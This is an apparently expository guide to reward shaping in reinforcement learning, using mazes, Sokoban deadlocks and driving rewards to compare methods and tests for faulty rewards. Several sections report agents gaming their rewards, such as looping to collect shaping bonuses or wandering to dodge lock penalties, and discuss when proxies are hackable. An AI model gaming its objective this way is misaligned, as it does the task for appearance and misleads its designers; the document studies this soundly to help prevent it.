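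Feng and colleagues recorded a starker case of direct reward in online shopping. Over 100 training steps, the average score from a fixed judging model rose from 0.19 to 0.91, while the share of completed purchases fell from 3.9% to 0.6%.

Müller and Kudenko did not test Sokoban, and their method has no special score for positions that never lead to success; it scores them by how they look. After the two greedy pushes, the worked level has one box on a target, so a model comparing pictures would probably rate it as closer to finished than the start. Under the guarantee, solving the level would still be the best policy, but the first large reward would again go to the wrong pushes. Setting the potential to zero on positions flagged by a table of dead squares would help on many levels, though not on this one.

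## Training methods that escape or avoid dead ends

Potentials that account for walls and traps can take a lot of computation. A designer can instead keep a simple distance measure and change how the agent trains, but escaping local optima and avoiding deadlocks can require opposite changes. An agent stuck at a local optimum has to try moves that look worse. In Sokoban, an agent has to avoid moves that make the level unsolvable, including many it hasn't tried. Encouraging exploration can therefore help an agent in a maze but hurt it in Sokoban, and encouraging caution can do the opposite.

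### Two attempts that push each other apart

Sibling Rivalry, the remedy from *Keeping Your Distance*, estimates where the local optimum is from where the agent's own attempts end:

1. The agent makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal, with the same policy.
2. An attempt that reaches the goal earns 1. Any other attempt earns min(0, −d(end, goal) + d(end, other end)), so ending near the other attempt lowers its reward.
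3. The learner always uses the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It uses the nearer one only if that attempt reached the goal or ended within a distance ε of the other.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

In the small maze from the first section, early attempts mostly end at or near S. The table shows an attempt's score when the other attempt ended at S.

| Where the attempt ends | Plain distance reward | Sibling Rivalry, other attempt at S |
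|---|---|---|
| At S | −4 | −4 |
| 1 cell along the route | −4.12 | −3.12 |
| 2 cells along | −4.47 | −2.47 |
| 3 cells along, at the first corner | −5 | −2 |
| 4 cells along | −4.24 | −1.08 |
| 5 to 9 cells along | −3.61 to −1 | 0 |
| At G | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first five steps now raises the score, so S is no longer a local optimum. The next few cells all score 0, but only while the other attempt ends at S. If the two attempts end five and seven cells along, their straight-line distances from G are 3.61 and 2.24, and they are 2 apart. They earn −3.61 + 2 = −1.61 and −2.24 + 2 = −0.24, so the attempt nearer the goal scores higher again. Once the agent has mastered the task, both attempts reach the goal and earn 1, as they would with the sparse reward.

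The third step keeps the agent from being drawn back to S. If one attempt stays at S and the other reaches the corner, the attempt at S still scores higher, at −1 against −2. But with ε below 3, the learner ignores the attempt at S and learns only from the one at the corner. That attempt's score of −2 is better than the average of about −3 for random attempts paired with one at S.

A small ε also makes the learner discard real progress. An attempt that ends five cells along is nearer to the goal than S, so the learner ignores it too unless ε is at least 3.61. Trott and colleagues tried thresholds from 0 to 10 in their 10-by-10 maze. With low values, the agent made slow progress and its attempts drifted apart, while with high values it settled in the same corridor as plain PPO. Values in between worked, but the usable range shrank as the detour grew longer.

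Experiments compared Sibling Rivalry with two methods that learn from a sparse reward. One adds a curiosity bonus when a network fails to predict what happens next. The other, hindsight replay, learns from failed attempts. The numbers for the mazes are runs that found the goal.

| Task | Sibling Rivalry | Curiosity | Hindsight replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-by-10 maze | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
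| U-shaped maze, four-legged robot | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Copying a pattern of pixels | learned | failed | learned quickly |

Agents trained with a second kind of curiosity bonus, random network distillation, never found the goal in the 10-by-10 maze. Agents trained with Sibling Rivalry also learned to build structures accurately in Minecraft, where agents trained with the plain distance reward had learned to stop placing blocks.

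The comparison somewhat favours Sibling Rivalry because only its agents received a distance reward. Curiosity combined with the distance reward might have done better than either alone, but Trott and colleagues did not report that combination. The results still show that a distance reward can help in these mazes if something keeps the agent from settling in a local optimum.

Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, object that adding points to avoid could create even more local optima, with no guarantee of a solution. For example, suppose the top corridor of the small maze continued three cells past the first corner and then stopped. If S were permanently the point to avoid, ending at the corner would score −2 and ending at the new dead end would score −1.21. The agent would have to pass through the lower-scoring corner to get out,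 so the dead end would be a new local optimum.

Trott and colleagues had raised the same objection to using a fixed point to avoid, so the point in their method moves. If the agent's attempts start to gather in a dead end, the dead end becomes the point to avoid. This makes it harder for the agent to settle in the wrong place, but they hypothesize that training will behave this way and do not prove it. The objection therefore still applies, although it is weaker against a moving point.

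Sibling Rivalry could also help with Sokoban's greedy push, because every attempt starts from a fresh level. In the worked level, the distance between two endings could be the number of squares the boxes would have to move. If the other attempt ended in the greedy deadlock, then idling, pushing the upper box into the corner and repeating the deadlock all score −1, while placing the lower box correctly scores 0. But the method doesn't detect deadlocks themselves, so an agent that places the lower box correctly and then pushes the upper box into the corner still scores 0, although the level is now unsolvable.

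### Starting next to the goal

Reverse curricula avoid the local optimum by starting the agent near the goal and gradually moving its starting point away. In the small maze, an agent one cell from G needs only one lucky move. Once it has learned that move, it can start two cells away and again needs only one lucky move. Learning the whole route takes about forty tries, as it did with a bonus for every correct move, but the reward can stay sparse.

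Florensa and colleagues choose the starting points automatically. From a known goal state, the program takes short sequences of random actions and records where they lead. It trains the agent from those states and keeps the ones from which the agent sometimes but not always succeeds. It then takes random actions from these to find new starting points. It also reuses some older starting points so that the agent doesn't forget how to finish.

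The method needs a simulator that can start from any state. It also assumes that random actions can lead from the goal to every starting point and back. A robot arm with a ring on a peg satisfies this assumption, because the arm can lift the ring off again.

A curriculum built by making random moves from the solved position can fail in Sokoban. When the worked level is solved, the player is shut in the upper room and can't move either box. Random moves from there produce only six positions, all of them already solved, so the curriculum never gives the agent a box to push. Shoham and Elidan say more generally that this kind of curriculum will not work where an agent can easily reach a deadlock.

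Playing backwards by pulling the boxes avoids this problem. But Shoham and Elidan also object that the strategy that works near the end may be wrong for the beginning. In one of their examples, the player first has to push boxes away from the targets to clear a path. An agent trained close to the solution would have learned to push boxes towards the targets.

Another kind of curriculum does work in Sokoban. Shoham and Elidan describe a 2020 program by Feng, Gomes and Selman that practises on versions of a hard level with fewer boxes. It trains separately on each level it has to solve, which takes 120 hours of GPU time. Shoham and Elidan's program, which learns from other levels, takes a few minutes on one CPU core.

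### Rewarding new places

Novelty-based exploration encourages an agent to leave a local optimum by rewarding it for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. Some methods count visits, while others use curiosity bonuses. Novelty search applies the same idea to a population of programs, and it solved Lehman and Stanley's hard maze in 39 of 40 runs.

The bonus rewards the agent for reaching new places whether or not they are useful. Trott and colleagues tested a reward for the number of different regions the agent visited in an episode. It helped the agent find the goal slightly faster than Sibling Rivalry did, but less reliably across the two mazes. An agent can raise this reward by exploring the maze without ever reaching the goal.

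In Sokoban, many new states are deadlocks. From the start of the worked level, the player can reach seven new arrangements of the boxes. Four are unsolvable, two are on the way to the solution and one is the solution. A novelty bonus rewards the unsolvable arrangements as much as the others, and the two greedy pushes reach two of the unsolvable ones in two moves.

This does less harm if training restarts the level after each attempt. The bonus for the greedy push shrinks as the agent repeats it, so other pushes become more attractive. The agent loses only the rest of each deadlocked episode. Without restarts, the first push that causes a deadlock would end its learning. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measured this in simulated robot tasks, varying how much of the damage an agent could reverse. As more of the damage became permanent, agents without resets consistently got trapped, while agents that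 restarted after each episode kept learning.

### A box that the reward ignores

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) contains the standard example of harm from an irreversible push, a small Sokoban-like side-effects task in which a box is in the agent's way but isn't part of the goal. The agent loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal square. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down to where it can't move it back, while on a slightly longer route it pushes the box right and can still return it.

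The visible reward doesn't depend on the box, so the shortest route maximizes it. A hidden score subtracts another 5 if the box ends next to a continuous wall and 10 if it ends in a corner, so a detour of up to nine steps scores better than leaving the box in a corner. DeepMind researchers tested two standard learning agents on their set of tasks. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well, but neither did well on the hidden scores of tasks like this one, as expected, since nothing in training penalized them for where they left the box.

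Leike and colleagues review several penalties that might make an agent careful without a separate rule for every object:

- **Difference from doing nothing.** The agent loses reward according to how far the world is from where it would have been if the agent had never acted. The result depends on which features the designer measures. The penalty can also discourage the agent from pursuing its goal, or encourage it to undo the result afterwards.
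- **Influence.** The agent loses reward for having a lot of control over its future surroundings. But control is not the same as damage, and minimising it can create perverse incentives.
- **Difficulty of going back.** The agent loses reward if it can't return to an earlier state, such as the start, or can do so only at a high cost.
- **Uncertainty about the reward.** The agent treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and avoids risks in situations where that evidence is unclear.

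Penalising the agent for differences from the result of doing nothing would work badly in Sokoban, where the task is to move boxes. In the worked level, the solution moves boxes three squares in total, the greedy deadlock moves them two, and idling moves them none, so the solution gets the largest penalty. Penalising actions the agent can't undo looks more promising, because every deadlock in the level begins with such an action.

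### Learning which actions cannot be undone

An agent can estimate whether an action is reversible from the order in which it sees states. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues train a network to put pairs of events from the agent's experience into chronological order. If the network can order a pair reliably, as when a broken vase always comes after an intact one, the change is probably irreversible. The agent can probably move freely between two states that appear in either order equally often.

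For a move from state s to state s′, the score is roughly

ψ = (times s′ comes after s) / (times both appear, in either order).

A score near 0.5 suggests a reversible action, and a score near 1 an irreversible one. No one has to label the actions. A controller can use the score to reject every action above a threshold. A milder version allows these actions but subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent can still take them if they lead to enough reward.

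The difference matters in Sokoban because solving a level usually requires irreversible pushes. In the worked level, the player can't undo any push at all, including the three in the solution. A controller that rejected irreversible actions would never push a box. With a penalty, the result depends on its size. Here are the returns under DeepMind's 2017 reward, without discounting, if each irreversible push also costs a fixed amount:

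| Policy | Irreversible pushes | No penalty | Penalty 0.75 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve in 18 moves | 3 | 10.2 | 7.95 | 4.2 | −13.8 |
| Place the lower box, then wait | 1 | −11.0 | −11.75 | −13.0 | −19.0 |
| Never push | 0 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 | −12.0 |
| Two greedy pushes | 2 | −11.0 | −12.5 | −15.0 | −27.0 |

A penalty of 0.75 ranks the failures sensibly, with the correct first push above idling and the greedy deadlock at the bottom. This is partly luck, because the greedy push needs a second push before it earns anything. With a penalty above 1, never pushing becomes the best of the failures, which creates a new local optimum where an agent that hasn't yet found the solution may learn to leave the boxes alone. Above 7.4, never pushing is the best policy overall. This last threshold is lower on longer levels. For example, it is 0.7 if a four-box level takes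 50 moves and 30 of them are irreversible pushes.

The penalty is crude because it applies equally to correct and fatal pushes. Checking whether the agent can undo an action is right for the gridworld, but in Sokoban the agent needs to avoid pushes that make the level unsolvable, and the order of events doesn't show which pushes those are.

The estimate can also be wrong. In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) point out that the network learns from the agent's behaviour. If an agent always walks straight from S to G in the small maze, the network sees the cells in only one order, so every step looks irreversible. They also criticise the fixed time window, which misses longer ways back, and the single threshold for all situations. A low threshold blocks harmless actions, while a high one allows damaging actions.

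Their replacement directly counts how often the agent returns to a state it has just left. After each action, the program waits up to K steps for the agent to return, and a running average of the results estimates the probability of returning. The lower the estimate, the more reward the agent loses. This estimate, too, depends on the agent's policy, because an agent may be able to return but have no reason to.

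Sorstkins and colleagues also let the program move the agent back one step when an action turns out much worse than expected. In CliffWalking, where the agent walks along the edge of a cliff, the full method reduced falls by more than 99.8% and raised the average return by 55%. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9% and raised the return by 65.7%. They also tested the method with parts removed and found that stepping back was the critical component.

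We can learn little about deadlocks from those numbers, because no mistake in either game is permanent. An agent that falls in CliffWalking loses 100 points and returns to the start, and one that takes an illegal action in Taxi only loses points. In Sokoban, the fatal push also might not set off the trigger. With a distance reward, that push earns more than a new agent expects, so the program would not take it back unless the penalty for irreversibility was larger.

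*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets a language-model agent rewind further. After a failed branch in Sokoban, the game returns to an earlier step, and the model writes a short note on what it tried and what happened. Its instructions are to look for boxes in corners, against walls or away from targets they can reach. These checks cover the common deadlocks but not the one in the worked level. Any method that rewinds needs a game or simulator that can restore an earlier state.

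### Keeping exploration away from dead ends

Secure exploration limits how often the agent tries an action, based on how likely that action is to lead to a dead end. Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, define a dead end as a state from which every choice eventually leads to an undesired ending. They focus on tasks where dead ends are common and the reward is far away. They compare these tasks to crossing a bridge, where a random explorer almost always falls off before reaching the other side.

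The agent learns a second set of values, separate from those for the task. A bad ending counts as −1, everything else as 0, and there is no discounting. The value Q_D of an action is then minus the probability of a bad ending if the agent does its best to avoid one afterwards. The method caps the probability of choosing the action at

1 + Q_D(s, a).

Fatemi and colleagues cap the probability of choosing an action based on its risk of leading to a dead end. An action that certainly leads to one has a value of −1, so the agent never tries it. If the risk is 30%, the agent can choose the action with a probability of at most 0.7. The cap works with any exploration method, and they tested it with random exploration on tasks including the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

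A random player with unlimited time solves the Sokoban level in the worked example once in 174 attempts. If the cap used correct values and so ruled out every fatal push, the same player would always solve it eventually.

Those values are hard to learn because a deadlocked level has no natural bad ending. If the designer ends the episode with −1 when no push is possible, the second greedy push gets a value of −1, but the first gets 0 because the player can avoid the bad ending by walking around forever. If every episode that ends unsolved counts as −1 instead, deadlocks have the right value, but this is just the sparse reward with 1 subtracted, and the agent has to solve the level to learn that the start is safe.

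Two later methods address errors in the estimates. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) trains one value function to predict death and another to predict recovery, and flags a patient's state only if both estimates are poor. In a small grid test, incomplete training left errors in both functions, so it was useful to check both. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) addresses excessive caution. An agent may judge a state hopeless because its current policy would fail there, although a more careful policy could still escape. The method therefore trains a separate policy only to stay safe, and treats a state as a dead end if even that policy would fail.

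This second method can separate safe states from dead ends with a single threshold if failure always follows a dead end within H steps. With a penalty of 1 for failure and a discount factor γ, the discounted penalty under the safest policy is 0 from a safe state and at least γᴴ⁻¹ from a dead end. For H = 120 and γ = 0.99, that minimum is about 0.30, so a threshold of 0.15 would separate the two if the estimates were accurate. As with secure exploration, applying the method to Sokoban would first require a rule that counts a deadlock as a failure.

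An agent can learn to identify dead ends from an outside judge's labels. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states, so that a robot can ask for help instead of wasting time in them. It uses binary search to reduce the number of labels needed. Labelling the middle state of an attempt shows which half contains the first irreversible state, and the search then repeats in that half. The same search would work in Sokoban, because a deadlocked level stays deadlocked. A solver could find the push that caused the deadlock in a 120-move episode with seven checks instead of 120. Because the solver would label states by whether the level was still solvable, the classifier wouldn't confuse necessary pushes with ones that cause deadlock.

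*REVERSAL-BENCH* also tested a safety system that intervenes before an irreversible failure. The system could accurately predict whether a state was recoverable, but intervening worked mainly when the robot could still avoid the failure. Similarly, a Sokoban agent has to check whether a push would cause a deadlock before making it.

### Penalising robots for getting stuck

Directly penalising an agent for being stuck may reduce how often it gets stuck without helping it finish. De Klerk (2025), in *Mitigating dead- and live-locks in Machine Learning-based Multi-Agent Path Finding*, tested this with simulated robots that share a grid and often block one another as each heads for its own goal. De Klerk counts a robot as deadlocked if it collides three steps in a row or waits for ten steps when it is not at its goal, and as livelocked if it keeps moving but repeats the same pattern three times.

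The base reward was −0.075 for each move or wait away from the goal, −0.5 for a collision and 3 for finishing. De Klerk added a penalty of 0.1 for each deadlocked step and 0.05 for each livelocked one. Three other methods did not change the reward. Two gave the robots extra practice in situations where they had become stuck, either during training or afterwards. The third showed a stuck robot a temporary "phantom" obstacle to make it try another way, and did not change training.

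| Method | Average lock count per step | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.312 | 91.0% |
| Penalty for being stuck | 0.137 | 82.4% |
| Extra practice during training | 0.914 | 88.5% |
| Extra practice afterwards | 0.419 | 84.9% |
| Phantom obstacles | 0.234 | 92.6% |

The penalty more than halved the number of locks, yet the robots solved fewer problems. Without the penalty, failed attempts tended to contain more locks, so the lock count looked like a good proxy for failure. But a robot can avoid the penalty by wandering, since a walk that never repeats a pattern doesn't count as a lock. De Klerk thinks the robots did this, because they also took longer routes. He suspects that the penalties were too large compared with the other rewards. Smaller penalties might work better, but given these results, a method shouldn't be judged by its lock count alone.

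De Klerk's deadlocks, unlike Sokoban's, are patterns of behaviour that the robots can usually still escape. One robot can step aside and let the other pass, so a phantom obstacle can break the deadlock. When a Sokoban level is deadlocked, no change in the player's behaviour can make it solvable. A program can detect De Klerk's deadlocks by counting steps. This doesn't work in Sokoban, where a player can walk freely around an unsolvable level without meeting the step-count criteria, or stand still for ten moves in a solvable one.

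## How to test a reward function for these faults

A designer can find many of these faults before training by calculating returns by hand for a few short examples and checking whether the wrong behaviour has a higher return than the intended one. Greedy convergence is harder to predict, so the designer also has to watch for it during training.

### Ranking a few trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The designer writes down a few trajectories, such as ones where the player solves the level, reaches a deadlock, stays idle or walks in a loop, and ranks them from best to worst. The designer then calculates each trajectory's return, including the shaping reward, and checks whether sorting by return ranks them in the same order.

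| Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The loop beats the solution | Progress earns more than undoing it costs, or the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly |
| Idling beats the solution | The agent earns a bonus for every step in a good place, or the penalties are too large |
| The deadlock beats the solution | Partial progress earns too much, or the reward for solving comes too late |
| The deadlock beats idling | The best policy may be right, but early training will favour the deadlock |

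On the worked Sokoban level, DeepMind's 2017 reward passes the first three comparisons without discounting and fails the fourth.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the car that crashed a higher return than the parked one. Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how this happens with a simple example. A car earns 1 for each of four steps of progress and loses 1 for crashing, so it finishes with 3, while the parked car has 0.

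Getting single trajectories in the right order isn't enough, because most policies have uncertain results. Suppose arriving is worth 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The order is right, but a car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. The two are equal when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, or p = 5/6

where p is the chance of arriving. This reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues call p the indifference point. They converted it to kilometres per crash for the nine driving rewards and compared the results with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would still have favoured driving with 2,000 times as many crashes.

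The designer should repeat the ranking with the settings used in training, including the discount factor γ. Knox suggests working out how many steps it takes for discounting to shrink a reward to a tenth of its value. This takes 22 steps at γ = 0.9, 229 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, a crash 23 seconds away counts for only a tenth of its penalty at γ = 0.99. For tasks that end, Knox prefers to define the task without discounting and to treat the γ in the algorithm as a setting of the learner. A designer who does this should check the ranking at γ = 1, to see whether the reward describes the task, and again at the training γ, to see what the agent will learn to do.

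The time limit matters because a loop can keep earning reward until the limit, while a solution ends the episode. For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior scores highest when trajectories differ in length. Adding 0.3 per step to the 2017 Sokoban reward would give the greedy deadlock a total of 25, against 15.6 for the solution. Some programs also clip rewards. If they clip to between −1 and 1, a penalty of a million for a collision counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

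### Adding up the reward round a loop

A second test finds loops that the designer might not have thought to rank. For any loop of n moves from a state s back to itself, the test adds up the discounted shaping rewards and divides by 1 − γⁿ to get the value of repeating the loop forever. With potential-based shaping, the discounted rewards around the loop add up to γⁿΦ(s) − Φ(s), so this value is −Φ(s) for every loop through s.

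Suppose s has a potential of −3, a neighbouring state has −2, and γ = 0.99. The table compares the results for two loops.

| Shaping reward | Stand still | Step to the neighbour and back |
|---|---|---|
| γΦ(next) − Φ(current) | 3 | 3 |
| The same without γ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gains only, no penalty for losses | 0 | 50.3 |

If the results in a row differ, the reward is not potential-based. The size of the difference shows how much this matters. An extra 0.5 may be harmless if the goal is worth 10, but an agent that can earn 50 by stepping back and forth has little incentive to finish.

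The loop test can't detect a reward for causing a deadlock, because no loop leads from a deadlock back to a solvable position. The designer has to find that fault by ranking trajectories.

### The case against unsafe shaping

Ranking trajectories and comparing indifference points are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Another is to look for unsafe shaping. They count shaping as safe if it has a guarantee, such as preserving the optimal policies, or if the designer has a persuasive argument that it does no harm. Their general rule is that a reward should measure outcomes and not prescribe how to achieve them.

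In one of Knox's grid worlds, the agent's purpose is to reach a goal quickly. A reward of −1 per move measures exactly that. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal favours endless circling, as in the bicycle example. Also subtracting 1 for each move in any other direction gives the right behaviour, but only while the designer knows the best route and the goal doesn't move.

Of 19 papers on self-driving cars, 13 clearly used shaping. For example, their rewards encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane or avoid changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight defined the shaping reward separately from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

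A task reward can also trade off one goal against another, such as saving fuel against avoiding collisions. Knox and colleagues argue that this differs from a trade-off introduced by shaping. If the weights are right, burning more fuel to avoid a crash makes the trip better overall, whereas giving up safety to stay in the centre of the lane improves only the proxy. They also warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, so a designer who looks only at early progress may think it has helped.

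One objection is that a realistic penalty for crashing could teach a beginner never to drive, which would be a local optimum. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or with a small crash penalty that gradually rises to its full value. The second suggestion, which they did not test, is itself a kind of shaping, but it is temporary and ends with the intended reward. Their argument is convincing against shaping that designers add to the task reward without checking it. It doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, although earlier experiments showed that even this can slow learning.

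### What to record during training

Knox recommends plotting the task return and the shaped return as separate curves. If the shaped return rises while the task return stays flat or falls, the agent is probably collecting shaping reward without doing the task. The designer should apply the discount factor when computing the shaped return, because the undiscounted sum can rise as the agent gets worse. It also helps to record how each episode ended and how often the agent revisited a state.

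| Pattern in the records | What to suspect |
|---|---|
| More repeated states as shaped return rises | A profitable loop |
| Time-outs in one spot near the goal | A local optimum, or a bonus for waiting |
| Deadlocks soon after a rewarded push | Greedy progress |
| Varied time-outs and no successes | Too little exploration to find the goal |

In Sokoban, a state includes the positions of the boxes, and counting deadlocks accurately requires a solver.

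A designer often can't tell from the records alone whether the reward or the learner is at fault. One test, which Knox and colleagues suggest for finding loopholes, is to take a failed episode, change it just enough to correct the bad behaviour, and compare the two returns under the training reward. If the failed version has the higher return, as with the circling bicycle, the reward needs changing. If the corrected version has the higher return, as with the maze agent that never leaves S, the agent has missed a better policy, and the designer should look at exploration or choose a more helpful potential.

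### Trial and error

Most designers train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and try again. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their latest reward function this way. This method risks overfitting, where a reward is tuned to one algorithm and its settings and works badly with others.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They varied the discount factor, learning rate and algorithm. Knox reports that the rankings of reward functions under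 different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations below 0.2.

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for this task. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward. One tried a reward that would have scored 138,092 with another algorithm, then settled on one that scored 1,031 with that same algorithm. And 53% wrote a reward whose best policy didn't do the task properly when food and water were far apart.

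A common cause was rating each state by itself, which 83% of the experts did. One expert chose a plausible order, giving 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. But if the food is 15 steps from the water, an agent that stays by the water earns about 0.2 per step, while one that goes for the food usually gets thirsty on the way and loses 4 or 5 points per trip on average. The best policy under this reward is therefore to stay by the water and never eat. Ranking those two trajectories by hand would have exposed the mistake.

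Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when a designer is either tuning a separate shaping reward or changing the task reward after learning something new about what counts as success.

### Scoring agreement with a person's ranking

A designer with many trajectories can replace the comparison by eye with a score. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks pairs of trajectories, and the program ranks the same pairs by return. With no ties, the score is

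(P − Q)/(P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. It runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, the four options are arriving, staying parked, crashing and the 90% gamble. The reward orders five of the six pairs correctly but puts the gamble above staying parked, so it scores 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

In their experiment, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water task. They picked the function that trained better agents in 65% of choices without the score and 93% with it. The test was fairly easy because the reward functions were already written and the "expert" ranking came from the true measure of success. Twelve varied trajectories gave nearly the same scores as 1,200 in this small task.

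*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which another 11 practitioners set the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the designers had seen the score, and 20% of the time if they hadn't. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The work was also slow even with the score. Designers who saw it changed the weights about 44 times each, compared with about 50 times for those who didn't.

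The score gives every disagreement the same weight, so swapping the solution with the deadlock lowers it no more than swapping two harmless failures. The designer should therefore still check the top of the ranking separately. Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if all the trajectories start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely. If the recorded trajectories are short, the potential of the last state can change their ranking.

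### When optimising a proxy can't make things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, ask when a designer could optimise a proxy without any risk of this kind. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, or "gameable", if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. The proxy is unhackable if no such pair exists, so a policy with a higher proxy return never has a lower true return.

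A proxy reward that ignores the difference between two outcomes can score a worse policy higher, even if it never puts outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose solving a puzzle is truly worth 10, idling 0 and a deadlock −5, and the proxy differs only in scoring a deadlock as 0. A policy that solves the puzzle 30% of the time and otherwise causes a deadlock has a true return of 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 and a proxy return of 3. Idling returns 0 on both, so switching from idling to this policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true one.

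Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens with almost every proxy if the agent can use any policy, including random mixtures of actions. Expected return is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. One can picture the policies as points in a region and each reward as a slope across it. If the two slopes point in even slightly different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. The only exceptions are slopes in the same direction, which rank all policies identically, and a flat slope, which gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping belongs to the first exception because it adds the same constant to every policy's return.

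Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always choose the same action in each state, doesn't help, because both sets still contain a small region in which the slopes can disagree. But if the agent has only a finite number of policies, for example because it can never act at random, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't just copy the true ranking. In the puzzle example, the proxy is unhackable if the agent must always solve, always idle or always cause a deadlock. Most learning algorithms act at random during training, so designers can seldom rely on this exception.

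The definition is so strict that it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the harmful policies. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising deliberately imperfect proxies led to reward gaming in five of nine settings. The theorem is a good reason not to assume that a proxy is safe, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a given proxy is.

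Designers often trust a proxy because it correlates with the goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) explains that this correlation holds under a particular base policy, the one that produced the data. In its traffic example, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the human drivers. The paper defines reward hacking as this kind of drop in true reward below the base policy's level.

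The same thing can happen in the worked Sokoban level. Along the 18-move solution, the correlation between the box distance and the number of moves left is 0.86. Experts never make the fatal push, so their games contain no positions in which the distance falls and the level becomes unsolvable. A designer who studied only those games would think box distance an excellent proxy. The designer should measure the correlation again on the trained agent's own episodes, and compare the agent's task success with that of the policy that supplied the original data.

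### Diagnosing rewards written by language models

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a language model could repair its own reward functions from this sort of evidence. Nine of the 13 tasks were grid worlds with obstacles such as doors, lava and hidden keys, and in the other four a simulated robot had to reach or run. Common faults included reward flooding and errors about the program's interface, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. Occasionally the shaping reward was too small to have much effect.

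One reward function gave a bonus of 0.02 for every step forward in a task that required finding a key and opening a door. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The loop test would have shown this fault before training, because a bonus of that size, collected forever, is worth more than the reward for reaching the goal.

In the grid worlds, the repair procedure trained an agent for 500 episodes and then applied simple rules. An average shaped return above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested flooding. If both were below 0.1, the shaping was probably too weak. The model received the results and any warnings, and rewrote the function up to three times. The table gives average success rates at the end of the full training run.

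| Task | No shaping | One attempt by the model | After diagnosis | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Lava with a gap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Blocked door, then a box | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

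Much of the gain came from telling the model about common faults rather than diagnosing its particular mistake. When the model received only the numerical results and a request to improve, its revised functions reached success rates of 68.6% on the first task and 11.5% on the second. Adding a general list of faults raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. Wang and colleagues then gave three models the list and a full description of the interface before the models' first attempt. In six comparisons, diagnosis changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. All the functions they evaluated now used the interface correctly.

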